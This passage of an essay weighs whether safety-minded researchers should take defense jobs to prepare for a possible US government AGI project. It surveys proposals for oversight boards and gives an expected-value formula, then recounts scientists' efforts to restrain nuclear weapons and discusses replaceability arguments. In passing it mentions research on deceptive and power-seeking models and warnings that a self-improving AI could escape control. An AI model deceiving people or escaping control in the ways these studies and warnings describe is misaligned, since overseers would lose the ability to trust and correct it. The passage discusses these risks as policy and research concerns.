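The problem for premise 2 is that the project would also need people from outside. In Aschenbrenner's version, the core team comes from the merged labs. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests looking for board members at CAISI and at independent groups such as Redwood Research and METR, which evaluates frontier models, because the project may have drafted many of the labs' own staff. Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests people who have tested defense technology, for example at DARPA. The researcher with two job offers could therefore become a candidate by taking either job.

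The civilian job might even be the better qualification. Hastings-Woodhouse warns against assuming that someone who has published strong machine learning research is a good judge of catastrophic risk, and cites a survey in which most of 111 AI experts had not heard of basic concepts in AI safety. Five years studying deceptive models would probably prepare someone better than five years reviewing contracts on a secret network. If officials want an outsider enough, they can sponsor that person's clearance, and the CNAS proposal to clear experts in advance would shorten the wait.

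Meanwhile, the government seems to be losing the expertise it would need. The Defense Department, for example, has halved its testing office, and its responsible AI office is mostly empty. An October 2026 commentary in Federal News Network, *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it*, called for an immediate effort to rebuild that expertise. Generous and colleagues describe a related shortage at the national laboratories, whose AI efforts they consider too small to protect the country from strategic surprise. None of this establishes how many AI specialists the government has lost overall, because the cuts concern particular offices and the laboratories' shortage is one of scale.

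Scarcity makes each remaining specialist more valuable if a project does start. It also suggests that people who plan to wait in these jobs could lose the job or the clearance before then. Premise 2 depends on their still having both when the project begins.

### How much authority they would have

Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the board binding power over large training runs and the internal use of new models. Most precedents are weaker. In 1945, four physicists advised the committee that considered the use of the atomic bomb, but they were not full members and their advice was not binding. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees US nuclear weapons sites, is a better model for appointments. The president nominates its members, the Senate confirms them, and the law requires them to have expertise in nuclear safety. But the Department of Energy can reject this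 board's recommendations as long as it responds to them. The closest precedent for binding power is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian reactors.

One advantage of a single project over today's labs is that, with no domestic competitors, it could apply one set of danger thresholds to all frontier work. A company that pauses today may lose to a less careful competitor. Aschenbrenner makes a similar point about using some of a lead to solve safety problems.

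Competition with China would remain, however, and would probably be the reason the project existed. A board that voted for a six-month pause would be opposing the purpose Congress had funded. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes to confine the board to technical safety and leave strategy to others, but concedes that fear of falling behind could affect how much risk its members accept. Aschenbrenner, who thinks the project is the only sane option, is not confident that the government would make such choices competently.

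Premise 3 is therefore the weakest of the four unless Congress acts first. Without a statute, the safety staff would have whatever influence the project's director chose to give them. A director who respected them might give them a lot, but someone who spends years preparing to join the safety staff cannot know who the director will be.

### Whether preparing brings the project closer

Some supporters of a government project want it precisely for safety. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) proposes that the government compel the top AI companies to share their plans in confidence and work together on safety research. It divides AI research into three levels of risk:

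- *Low risk*: companies carry on as before.
- *Medium risk*: companies disclose their plans, submit to testing and outside audits, and keep their model weights private.
- *High risk*: companies may train the models only in secure government data centers with no connection to outside networks.

Researchers at those sites would study failures such as deception and power-seeking, partly by training models to misbehave on purpose. The plan would also train models far more powerful than companies could afford to build for profit, so researchers could see dangerous capabilities years early. The proposal argues that it is better to discover an unfriendly AI under controlled conditions, and that alarming results would give the government solid grounds to shut the research down. But it also acknowledges that the project might leap straight to superintelligence. People who joined the project for safety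 reasons would be helping to build the systems they feared.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, thinks any race to AGI is suicidal. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, Tegmark (2024) argues that a system better than people at general problem-solving would also be better at AI research, so it could improve itself rapidly. He says that nobody knows how to control such a system and that a race would leave no time to find out. He wants the United States to build what he calls Tool AI for industry, medicine and defense instead. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety also warned against a Manhattan Project for AI in a 2025 Economist article (announced by the Center as *Dan warns against a Manhattan Project for AI*).

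Other critics object mainly to secrecy and military control. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) expect a classified project to concentrate power, destroy public trust and provoke a race that China might win because it builds power plants so quickly. They favor a public, civilian program modeled on Apollo, with heavy spending on safety research and careful diplomacy. Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) accepts that a national project may be the most secure kind, but warns that other states could see it as a threat. It prefers a US-led partnership with allies, which would be less secure than a national project but more secure than a company. This might also open some posts to non-Americans.

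These are objections to the project, while premise 4 concerns the much smaller effect of one person's preparation. A tester who applies for a clearance does not cause the government to start an AGI project. The effect could be larger if hundreds of respected safety researchers did the same and officials took their readiness as a sign that the risks were under control, or if someone told people across Washington that the project was inevitable. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are already misdirecting AI policy.

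The value of this work also depends on what the person prepares. Methods for verifying an international limit on AI would be useful even if governments decided never to build AGI, and Hastings-Woodhouse would place that work outside the core project, perhaps at a national laboratory. Danger thresholds and pause procedures could also help private labs. Plans for a giant government data center help mainly if the project goes ahead, and they make the project easier to start.

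### At 10 percent and at 60 percent

The value of preparing inside government depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the chance of a government project, *d* the amount by which being inside raises the person's chance of getting a safety post, *a* the chance that the post has real authority, and *V* the value of holding a post that does. If preparing costs *C* in other useful work, and does not itself make things worse, it is worthwhile when

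*p* × *d* × *a* × *V* > *C*.

Suppose, for illustration, that being inside raises the person's chance of a post from 5 to 20 percent, so *d* is 0.15, and that *a* is 0.3. Suppose also that preparing takes two years in a defense job that achieves nothing else, and that the person would otherwise spend those years on civilian safety research. To justify the choice, the post would have to be worth about 444 years of that research if *p* is 10 percent, or about 74 years if *p* is 60 percent.

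A board member whose vote stopped a disastrous training run could easily be worth more than 444 years of ordinary research, while a tester whose reports nobody reads would not be worth even 74. The estimate of authority can therefore matter as much as the estimate of whether the project will happen. The two may also be connected, because if the chance of a project reaches 60 percent because US officials fear China, the safety staff may have less authority when it starts. With *a* at 0.1, the post would have to be worth about 222 years, so a sixfold rise in *p* would only have halved the requirement.

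If the chance of a government-run project is 10 percent, the researcher should choose between the two offers mostly on what each job would achieve now. That chance can decide the matter if the offers are otherwise about equal. It is easy to keep open the option of joining a project later. A US citizen who takes the civilian job can stay eligible for a clearance and get to know the officials who might later sponsor one. A public record of judging safety cases would help with a future application and be useful in the meantime.

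At 60 percent, it becomes reasonable to accept a somewhat worse job to be ready, especially one that involves testing frontier models on classified networks. A job in a targeting office would do much less to prepare someone for a safety board. Writing the board's powers into law would also become urgent, and congressional staff and outside lawyers can do that without joining the Defense Department. Someone who agrees with Tegmark that any such project would be disastrous might instead work on verification or campaign against the project.

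Even then, not everyone should go inside. If a METR evaluator has a 15 percent chance of a safety post and a defense tester has 20 percent, *d* is only 0.05, and the inside route loses most of its advantage. The December 31 deadline for external auditors should also create work close to frontier models for people without a clearance. Entering later is riskier for people who want to shape the project's first weeks, since they may still be waiting for a clearance when officials choose the board and set the first thresholds.

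Nobody can measure *p* precisely, but some events should raise it sharply. Examples include Congress funding a government-owned cluster for training frontier models, the president using the Defense Production Act to reserve chips for one, and security officials beginning to vet the labs' researchers in large numbers. Outside audits and release approvals are weaker evidence, because a government that meant to leave development with the companies would want them too.

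## What nuclear scientists achieved from inside and outside

People who expect a government AGI project usually picture the Manhattan Project, the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Its scientists' efforts to restrain the weapon they had helped create are unusually well documented. Most of those who objected went through official channels, hardly anyone resigned, and many more organized in public after the war. If inside influence works the way its advocates hope, the record should include decisions that went differently because a scientist was close to the people making them.

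### A letter from outside

The earliest success came from Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist with no government post who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In 1939, he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. He could not reach President Roosevelt himself, so he drafted a letter for his more famous colleague Albert Einstein to sign. Einstein (1939) warned in *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt* that uranium might make a new kind of weapon and urged quick action. Alexander Sachs, an economist who advised Roosevelt, delivered the letter on October 11.

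Roosevelt set up a committee and gave it $6,000 for research, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). The full industrial effort began two years later, a day before the attack on Pearl Harbor. By then a British committee had concluded that a bomb was feasible, and its findings probably influenced American officials more than the letter had. Szilard did get what he asked for, but his request was cheap and the president already feared Germany.

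Einstein later said he "would have never lifted a finger" if he had known that Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* recounts. Szilard joined the project's Chicago laboratory, and by 1945 he was trying to stop the government from using the weapon he had asked it to build.

### Leaving Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, began bomb research in Liverpool in 1939 for much the same reason as Szilard. He hoped that a British bomb would deter a German one. In January 1944 he moved to Los Alamos to work on the American bomb. That March, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, said over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. *Rotblat Account* describes Rotblat's shock at hearing this while thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying to hold down the German army.

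In October 1944 James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told Rotblat that according to new intelligence the Germans were not working on a bomb, and Rotblat decided to leave. Rotblat gave this date in a 1989 interview with the historian Martin Sherwin (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*). Sherwin was surprised because he had thought such information came only with a later Allied mission, but Rotblat was certain.

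The intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick dossier that accused Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat could easily disprove the dates in it, and the officer conceded that it was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official explanation was that Rotblat was worried about his wife in Poland, which was also true. A box with all his research notes and letters vanished on the train to New York, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

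Rotblat stopped contributing to the bomb, as he wanted, but his departure had no visible effect on the project. It could hardly have influenced colleagues who didn't know why he left. He later asked others who had also joined out of fear of Germany why they stayed. The most common answer was that they were curious whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives in Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral scruples about the work.

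Joseph Rotblat's political influence came after he resigned from the Manhattan Project in 1944. He helped found an association of British atomic scientists, which sent an exhibition about nuclear energy around the country by train. He also helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament, and he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with them. He could have done this work without resigning, but his year at Los Alamos gave him knowledge and standing that a complete outsider would have lacked.

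### The arguments of 1945

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had better access to political leaders than almost any other scientist. In 1944 he met Roosevelt and Churchill separately and urged openness with the Soviet Union to prevent a postwar arms race. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) reports that Roosevelt listened sympathetically and Churchill angrily refused. In September the two leaders signed an agreement that rejected his proposal. The agreement also called for surveillance of Bohr, according to a study by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis discussed in Langosco's *Linkpost* (2022).

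Szilard tried next, writing a memorandum for Roosevelt in March 1945 on how the bomb might endanger American cities. Einstein wrote again to get him an appointment, but Roosevelt died on April 12 with Einstein's letter unopened on his desk. Roosevelt had already sided with Churchill against Bohr, so Szilard seems unlikely to have succeeded even if Roosevelt had lived a little longer, though one commenter on Langosco's review suggests he might have. Szilard did meet James Byrnes, soon to be President Truman's secretary of state. By Szilard's account, Byrnes thought America's bomb would make the Soviets more manageable in Eastern Europe.

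On June 1 the Interim Committee, a small group of officials and science administrators under Secretary of War Henry Stimson, agreed that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. Ten days later seven scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, finished a report opposing a surprise attack. Accounts differ on whether they knew what the committee had concluded. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) says Arthur Compton, the laboratory's director, told them, while Byers thinks he probably did not.

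*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued against a surprise nuclear attack, whether or not states could agree to control nuclear weapons. If they could, a surprise attack would destroy the trust that an agreement needed. If they could not, an early attack would start an arms race while the American stockpile was still tiny, so it would be better to wait. The report favored revealing the bomb by exploding it over a desert or a barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations. It estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Truman and Groves had both expected a Soviet bomb to take decades, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hydrogen Bomb* (2014).

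Franck's group would have accepted using the bomb on Japan after a demonstration, if the United Nations and the American public approved. *False Dissenters* (2001) traces the belief that the group opposed any use to Compton, who gave officials slanted summaries of his colleagues' views. Compton sent the group's report to Stimson with a covering memo, which Byers reads as an attempt to blunt the report's effect. In the memo, Compton wrongly claimed that the report had left out two important considerations, and he promised that a panel of senior scientists would give their own view within days.

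That panel had the access that Franck and Szilard lacked. Its members were Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. On June 16 the panel wrote in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence et al., 1945) that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". It added that scientists had no special competence in the political and military problems the bomb raised. The Interim Committee agreed on June 21, according to OSTI, the Energy Department's office of scientific information.

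The committee had reached the same conclusion two weeks before the panel did, so their agreement does not show that the panel had influence. When the panel asked for something new, it got little. It wanted the United States to tell the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it and to invite their suggestions. The committee settled for having Truman mention a new weapon at the Potsdam conference, which he did in vague terms. After the bombings, the panel tried again. Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Letter from the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee*, told Stimson on August 17 that the country's safety depended more on preventing future wars than on better weapons. Byrnes replied through an official that an international agreement was not practical for the time being and that the scientists should continue their work.

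In Chicago, Szilard had meanwhile turned to a petition. His first version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), asked Truman to rule out atomic attacks in the current phase of the war, and 59 people signed it. He then weakened the demand to attract more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), dated July 17, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Sixty-nine colleagues signed with him, and 67 people signed a petition at the Oak Ridge site in Tennessee. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded Edward Teller not to circulate Szilard's petition, arguing that scientists had no business applying political pressure.

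Groves had insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who sent it through Groves's deputy to Groves, who held it until August. Stimson's assistant then filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman ever saw it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). Groves was also looking for grounds to punish Szilard. In a letter published as *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard* (1945), he asked Churchill's science adviser about a meeting with Szilard. Two later government lists sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and recorded when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that officials used the lists for retaliation. Few signers worked on weapons after the war, either because they could not get clearances or because they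 no longer wanted to.

Compton also ordered a poll of the Chicago staff that July. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, counted 150 votes:

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would end the war fastest with fewest American losses | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
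| Give a demonstration in the United States before Japanese representatives, then a new chance to surrender | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it in the war | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb secret and do not use it in the war | 3 | 2% |

When leaders receive advice as a summary, what they learn depends a great deal on who writes it. An official could add the top three rows and report that 87 percent accepted full use of the bomb at some point. Someone on Szilard's side could add the bottom four and report that 85 percent wanted something other than the fastest military use. The most popular option was also the vaguest, since a "military demonstration in Japan" might have meant an attack on an empty harbor or on a naval base full of people.

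Nobody outside the project could have made these objections before Hiroshima, because the public did not know that the bomb existed. Secrecy also let Groves decide who received the objections. It is hard to identify any decision about Hiroshima or Nagasaki that the dissenting scientists changed.

### From civilian control to the hydrogen bomb

After the bombings, scientists could speak to Congress and the newspapers. In late 1945 many of them organized against a bill that would have given military officers a large role in running atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress instead created the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The scientists succeeded as outsiders, using knowledge they had acquired inside. The Federation of American Scientists, which grew out of that campaign, counts this as a notable result in its *President's Message* but concedes that the scientists fell short of international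 control. A later study that Langosco cites concluded that an agreement on international control would have been likely only in radically different historical circumstances.

Three years later, some of the country's most trusted scientists advised the new commission against building the hydrogen bomb, a weapon in which an atomic bomb ignites a much more powerful fusion reaction. The Soviet test had just ended the American monopoly. Oppenheimer chaired the commission's General Advisory Committee, and eight of its nine members met on October 29 and 30, 1949. They judged that an imaginative, concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but all eight opposed such an effort (General Advisory Committee, 1949). Six of them, including Oppenheimer, thought the United States should never build the bomb. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite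 other nations to join a pledge against it. They thought this was possible even without inspectors, because other countries could detect a test from far away.

The same report recommended more effort on battlefield atomic weapons and on producing the material for bombs, so it was not a call for disarmament. Scientists were also divided. Teller, Lawrence and Luis Alvarez pushed hard for the hydrogen bomb, and the commission's report to Truman, in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* (1949), called some scientists "missionaries" for it. The commission also told Truman that it could not settle the question itself, although it usually decided on new weapon types after consulting the Defense Department.

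Truman turned to three officials. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, opposed the weapon, while Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Defense Secretary Louis Johnson supported it. On January 31, 1950, Lilienthal accepted defeat and went along with Acheson's draft. Truman announced the work that day and approved an all-out program in March. The United States tested its first hydrogen device, about 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, on November 1, 1952. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon less than a year later.

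In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York, who had directed a rival weapons laboratory, judged that the overruled committee was basically correct. A test two weeks after the first hydrogen explosion supports part of that view. The bomb used only fission, like the original atomic bombs, and produced about 500 kilotons, so the United States could have had enormous bombs without the new technology. It is much less certain that American restraint would have slowed the Soviets. Andrei Sakharov, who was then helping to design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have seen such restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness.

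Oppenheimer also lost his access because of the advice. The commission suspended his clearance in December 1953 and held a hearing the following spring. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* records that the commission's lawyer cross-examined him on whether he had opposed the whole weapon or only a crash program. Rabi testified that the government could simply have stopped consulting Oppenheimer (Polenberg 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). In June 1954 the commission voted four to one against restoring the clearance. The majority cited his character and associations and denied punishing him for his opinions, but scientists who had given unpopular advice still had good reason to worry.

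### Bethe and the test ban

Hans Bethe, who led theoretical physics at Los Alamos during World War II, also opposed the crash program. He argued that engineers could get a bigger bomb by improving existing designs. In 1950 he and 11 other physicists publicly asked the government to promise never to use a hydrogen bomb first. But after the Korean War began, Bethe returned to Los Alamos to work on the weapon, at first hoping to prove that nobody could build it. A new design by Teller and Stanislaw Ulam in 1951 ended that hope, and Bethe helped with the calculations. He later explained that somebody else would have done the work if he had not, and that being there might let him be a force for disarmament.

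For several years he had little to show for that second reason. Then in late 1957, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, President Eisenhower brought a committee of scientists into the White House. Eisenhower was already interested in banning nuclear tests, but Teller and Lawrence had told him that testing was necessary to develop cleaner weapons. The committee gave him other scientists to consult. In 1958 Bethe led a panel on whether the United States could detect secret Soviet tests, and its findings helped persuade Eisenhower to open technical talks.

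Experts from both sides met in Geneva that summer and designed a worldwide detection network. The difficult part was telling a small underground explosion from an earthquake, and new test data soon made this look harder than they had thought. In 1959 the physicist Albert Latter proposed that a country could muffle a test by setting it off in a huge cavern. Bethe checked the theory and found it correct, even though this finding damaged the case for the treaty he wanted. His honesty delayed the campaign somewhat, but it probably also made officials more willing to trust him.

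Negotiators never agreed on how many inspections an underground test ban would need, and they eventually set the problem aside. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where governments could detect them from a distance. The treaty left underground tests legal.

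Outsiders had created much of the demand for a test ban. Fallout became a public issue after an American test in March 1954 released more than two and a half times the energy its designers expected and contaminated nearby islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition for a test ban signed by more than 9,000 scientists, and volunteers in St. Louis collected children's baby teeth so that researchers could measure the radioactive strontium in them. Pauling could organize the petition without a security clearance, but outsiders could not easily have done the work of Bethe's panel, which needed secret data on how weapons behave.

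The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not stop the arms race. Most US nuclear tests took place after 1963, and those were underground. Any assessment of what Bethe achieved in his years inside has to weigh the treaty's results against his help in building the hydrogen bomb.

### Vietnam and the locks on weapons

JASON is a group of academic scientists who spend part of the summer on secret problems for the US government, mostly for the Defense Department. In 1966 one of its members, Freeman Dyson, heard a well-connected military man suggest using an occasional nuclear weapon in Vietnam to keep the enemy guessing. Dyson and three colleagues decided to study the idea. They disliked it on moral grounds but argued against it in military terms, which they thought officers would take seriously.

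Their March 1967 report concluded that nuclear weapons would bring no decisive advantage. Troops scattered in forest made poor targets, and replacing the existing air campaign against North Vietnam would have taken about 3,000 weapons a year. Large American bases would also be much more vulnerable than guerrillas if the Soviet Union or China responded by supplying similar weapons. In 1968 General William Westmoreland began planning for possible nuclear use, but President Johnson stopped him. No public evidence shows that the study influenced Johnson. An outsider could have reached most of the study's conclusions, but might not have gotten anyone in the Pentagon to read them.

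Another JASON group had a clearer effect that same summer, though not the one it intended. It proposed a barrier of electronic sensors across the routes that supplied enemy forces in South Vietnam, as an alternative to bombing the North. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara adopted the sensors, but the bombing continued. The sensors then helped American aircraft find targets in Laos.

A less public effort to secure American nuclear bombs in Europe went better. In late 1960 the Los Alamos physicist Harold Agnew toured bases there with members of Congress and saw the bombs on allied aircraft, guarded by a single American sentry. He worked with engineers at Sandia, another weapons laboratory, on an electrical lock that would make a bomb useless without a code. They showed it to Congress and the White House, and in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the American weapons assigned to NATO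 forces. Agnew was not a dissenter, and he later directed Los Alamos. An outsider would not have seen the problem or designed the lock.

### Sakharov inside and outside the Soviet system

Most of this evidence is American, but Sakharov's career offers a test under a government that tolerated far less dissent. As the leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, he could write to and even telephone the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In the late 1950s he published estimates that fallout would eventually harm thousands of people for every megaton exploded.

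At a meeting in July 1961, Sakharov passed Khrushchev a note arguing against a new round of tests. Khrushchev told the assembled scientists over dinner that Sakharov should leave politics to politicians. That autumn Sakharov helped build the largest bomb ever exploded. In 1962 he begged Khrushchev to cancel a test that merely duplicated another, but it took place anyway. That year he also took a colleague's suggestion to the minister responsible for nuclear weapons, that the Soviet Union revive the idea of a test ban that exempted underground tests. The minister was receptive, and Sakharov later believed that this had contributed to the 1963 treaty. Western governments had already proposed something similar, so it is uncertain how much he contributed.

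In 1968 Sakharov let his essay on disarmament and intellectual freedom circulate abroad, and the authorities barred him from secret work. He received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975 and spent most of the 1980s in internal exile. As an outsider, he reached millions of people who could never have read his notes to Khrushchev. They listened partly because he had built the bomb, so the influence he gained outside is hard to separate from his 20 years inside.

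### What the successes had in common

| Episode | Receptive leader | Technical question at the center | Organized public | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's letter, 1939 | Yes | Yes | No | A small committee, and later a huge program |
| Advice on bombing Japan, 1945 | No | Partly | No | No demonstration or delay |
| Civilian control, 1945–46 | Congress was divided | No | Yes | A civilian commission |
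| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | No | Partly | No | An all-out program |
| Test ban, 1957–63 | Yes | Yes | Yes | A ban on all but underground tests |
| Locks on weapons, 1960–62 | Yes | Yes | No | Locks on weapons in Europe |
| JASON's nuclear study, 1966–67 | Unclear | Yes | Yes, against the war | No known effect |

A receptive leader seems to matter most, although we risk calling leaders receptive only because they took the advice. Eisenhower is the best evidence that a leader can be receptive beforehand, since he wanted a test ban before anyone had shown him how to verify one. The campaign for civilian control suggests that a public movement can sometimes succeed without the president's support if Congress is undecided.

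Scientists also did better when officials needed them to answer a question. A president has to ask a physicist whether a seismograph can detect an explosion, but not whether to destroy a city, as Oppenheimer's panel itself said. The 1949 committee knew more than anyone about the hydrogen bomb, but its main objection was moral and political, and Acheson did not think he needed physicists to advise him on those matters.

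Burja and Lerangis conclude, more harshly, that only the decision-maker can reliably affect a decision. Langosco accepts a weaker version, that experts need to understand the institution well and have a concrete idea of how they will influence it. The weaker version fits the record better, because Bethe and Agnew both changed what presidents did without making the decisions themselves. But neither could have relied on having that influence in advance, and Bethe waited years for a president who wanted his help.

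The sample is also biased, because people remember the dramatic cases. A few days after Hiroshima, the government published an official history of the bomb that gave scientists most of the credit. It became a best-seller and, as Canales notes in The Atlantic, described an "extraordinary galaxy of scientific stars" at Los Alamos. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *General Groves invented the Atomic Bomb, not Oppenheimer* (2025) describes its message as American intellectual triumph. Readers who think of the bomb as the physicists' creation may overestimate how much say the physicists had over its use.

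Famous cases also distort the picture of dissent. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once Germany's failure was clear. But Rotblat said little about his reasons for 40 years, until an editor pressed him to write about them, and others may have left quietly without explaining why. Few people have heard of the 69 colleagues who signed with Szilard, some of whom probably suffered more for it than he did. The public also doesn't hear about a safety engineer who fixes a dangerous fault in secret. Agnew's locks suggest that the famous cases may make inside work look less effective than it was, at least on problems the military also wanted to solve.

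### How far the comparison with AI holds

In 1945 the state owned the whole bomb project. Physicists who objected could not take the work to a competitor, and Groves could finish the bomb without any one of them. Military AI now depends on private companies that also sell to civilian customers. Their researchers can change jobs and their executives can refuse a contract term, which gives scientists bargaining power that Szilard lacked. Much of that power lies inside the companies, however, and a researcher who takes the defense tester's job gives it up to help judge the product.

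Atomic bombs need rare material and enormous plants, so Franck's group could propose controlling them by rationing uranium. A stolen bomb design is useless without the material, while a stolen AI model needs only suitable computers. Large computing centers are visible, so governments might be able to limit training in roughly the way they could have limited uranium. But the test ban worked because a nuclear explosion in the air could be detected around the world, whereas an army can change its targeting software without producing any signal a foreign government could detect.

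Military AI may also have no equivalent of the decision to bomb Hiroshima. A few men made that decision within weeks, and anyone who was not at the June 1 meeting had no later chance to influence it. Military AI spreads through thousands of smaller decisions about failure thresholds, software updates and contract clauses. A careful official may change several of these in a year, but a petition to the president is a poor way to change them. In this respect, the nuclear record probably makes inside work on AI look less promising than it is.

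Secrecy has also changed, but in the opposite direction. Before Hiroshima, only insiders could object to the bomb because nobody else knew about it. Today journalists, legislators and civilian researchers argue openly about military AI and can test many of the same commercial models. The researcher with two offers could therefore do a good deal of Pauling's kind of work, and even some of Bethe's, from the civilian group. The defense job offers a better chance of answering a question that a commander or president asks. The value of that chance depends on whether anyone in charge is asking, and the researcher can try to find out before accepting by talking to the people who would read the test results.

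## Whether it matters that someone else would take the job

Hans Bethe opposed the hydrogen bomb and then helped with its calculations, partly because he thought somebody else would do them if he refused. People considering a defense AI job can say the same thing. The simplest argument from replaceability runs like this:

1. If this person declines the job, someone else will take it.
2. The other person will do the same work and cause the same harm.
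3. So the harm will happen whatever this person decides.
4. So the harm is no reason to decline.

One argument for taking these jobs is that someone else would do the same work anyway, so taking one makes no difference and is therefore permissible. Joseph Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos seems to support this, since the bomb project went on without him. But employers cannot always find a replacement, and in skilled work a replacement rarely does the job in the same way. Even if taking the job made no difference, many philosophers would deny that this makes it permissible.

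### MacAskill's version and a later apology

The best-known academic version of the replaceability argument is the philosopher William MacAskill's *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). It describes a hypothetical graduate, Sophie, who could save ten lives a week as a doctor for a charity. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she declined, the charity would hire someone slightly less efficient, who might save nine. Sophie would therefore make a difference of one life a week. MacAskill acknowledges in a footnote that replacement can be considerably more complicated.

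MacAskill used the argument that someone else would take the job to recommend well-paid careers to people who would give away much of their income. He extended it to careers he called morally controversial, including work for arms companies. If someone does no more harm in such a job than the person who would otherwise have had it, their donations can help some people without leaving anyone worse off. He did not extend the argument to careers he called reprehensible, such as contract killing.

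Safety-motivated people usually want influence from a defense job, which weakens the parallel with Sophie. Almost all the good her donations do is additional, because hardly anyone else in her job would have donated the money. An insider, like the charity doctor, does good through the job itself, and a replacement might have done some of that good too.

Targeting software also fits MacAskill's conditions badly. His clearest case is Sophie, a petrochemical engineer. Carbon dioxide harms everyone a little, so if she causes no more emissions than her replacement would have, her taking the job leaves nobody worse off. But two engineers would write targeting programs with different errors, so the choice of engineer would change who is killed. MacAskill recognizes this problem in financial trading, where a different trader would hurt different people. He replies that the harm can still be acceptable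 if it is an unintended side effect and the good is large enough. A targeting engineer can say this about civilians whom the software misidentifies, but it is much harder to say about the people it identifies correctly, because the software is meant to help attack them. MacAskill's argument therefore applies better to an arms company's accountant than to its targeting engineers.

The career-advice group 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill co-founded, spread the idea. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (80,000 Hours, 2015), the group apologized for sometimes suggesting that a person's direct impact is typically close to zero. It had also used this view as a partial defense of taking harmful jobs. The article said that replaceability makes a person's true impact smaller than it looks, but that it is hard to tell how much smaller. If the true impact is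 half the apparent one, then "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm".

### A formula and two invented jobs

Let q be the chance that someone else fills the post if this person declines. Let B and H be the benefit and harm that each candidate would cause in it, measured in the same units, and let A be the value of this person's best alternative. Then

net value = q[(B_you − B_other) − (H_you − H_other)] + (1 − q)(B_you − H_you) − A.

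If someone else would fill the post, only the differences between the two candidates count. If nobody would, all of this person's good and harm counts. The same formula has a shorter form:

net value = (B_you − H_you) − q(B_other − H_other) − A.

The simple argument is the special case in which q is 1 and the two candidates are identical. Everything except A then cancels out.

Consider an invented tester who knows how AI models can hide dangerous behavior. This tester would do 10 units of good in a defense testing office, mostly by keeping bad systems out of service, while the likely replacement would do 2. The tester would also do slightly more harm, 6 units against 5, because commanders might use a well-tested weapon more often. If q is 0.8, the value before subtracting A is

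0.8 × [(10 − 2) − (6 − 5)] + 0.2 × (10 − 6) = 6.4.

Now consider an invented engineer with a gift for targeting software. The engineer would do 2 units of good against the replacement's 1, and 12 units of harm against 8, because the better program finds more people to attack. With the same q, the value before subtracting A is

0.8 × [(2 − 1) − (12 − 8)] + 0.2 × (2 − 12) = −4.4.

These numbers are purely illustrative, and nobody has measured anything like them. They are useful for seeing how much each input matters when the others stay the same:

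| Change | Tester | Targeting engineer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | −4.4 |
| Someone else would certainly fill the post (q = 1) | 7.0 | −3.0 |
| Nobody else would fill it (q = 0) | 4.0 | −10.0 |
| The person does only as much good as the replacement | −1.6 | −5.4 |
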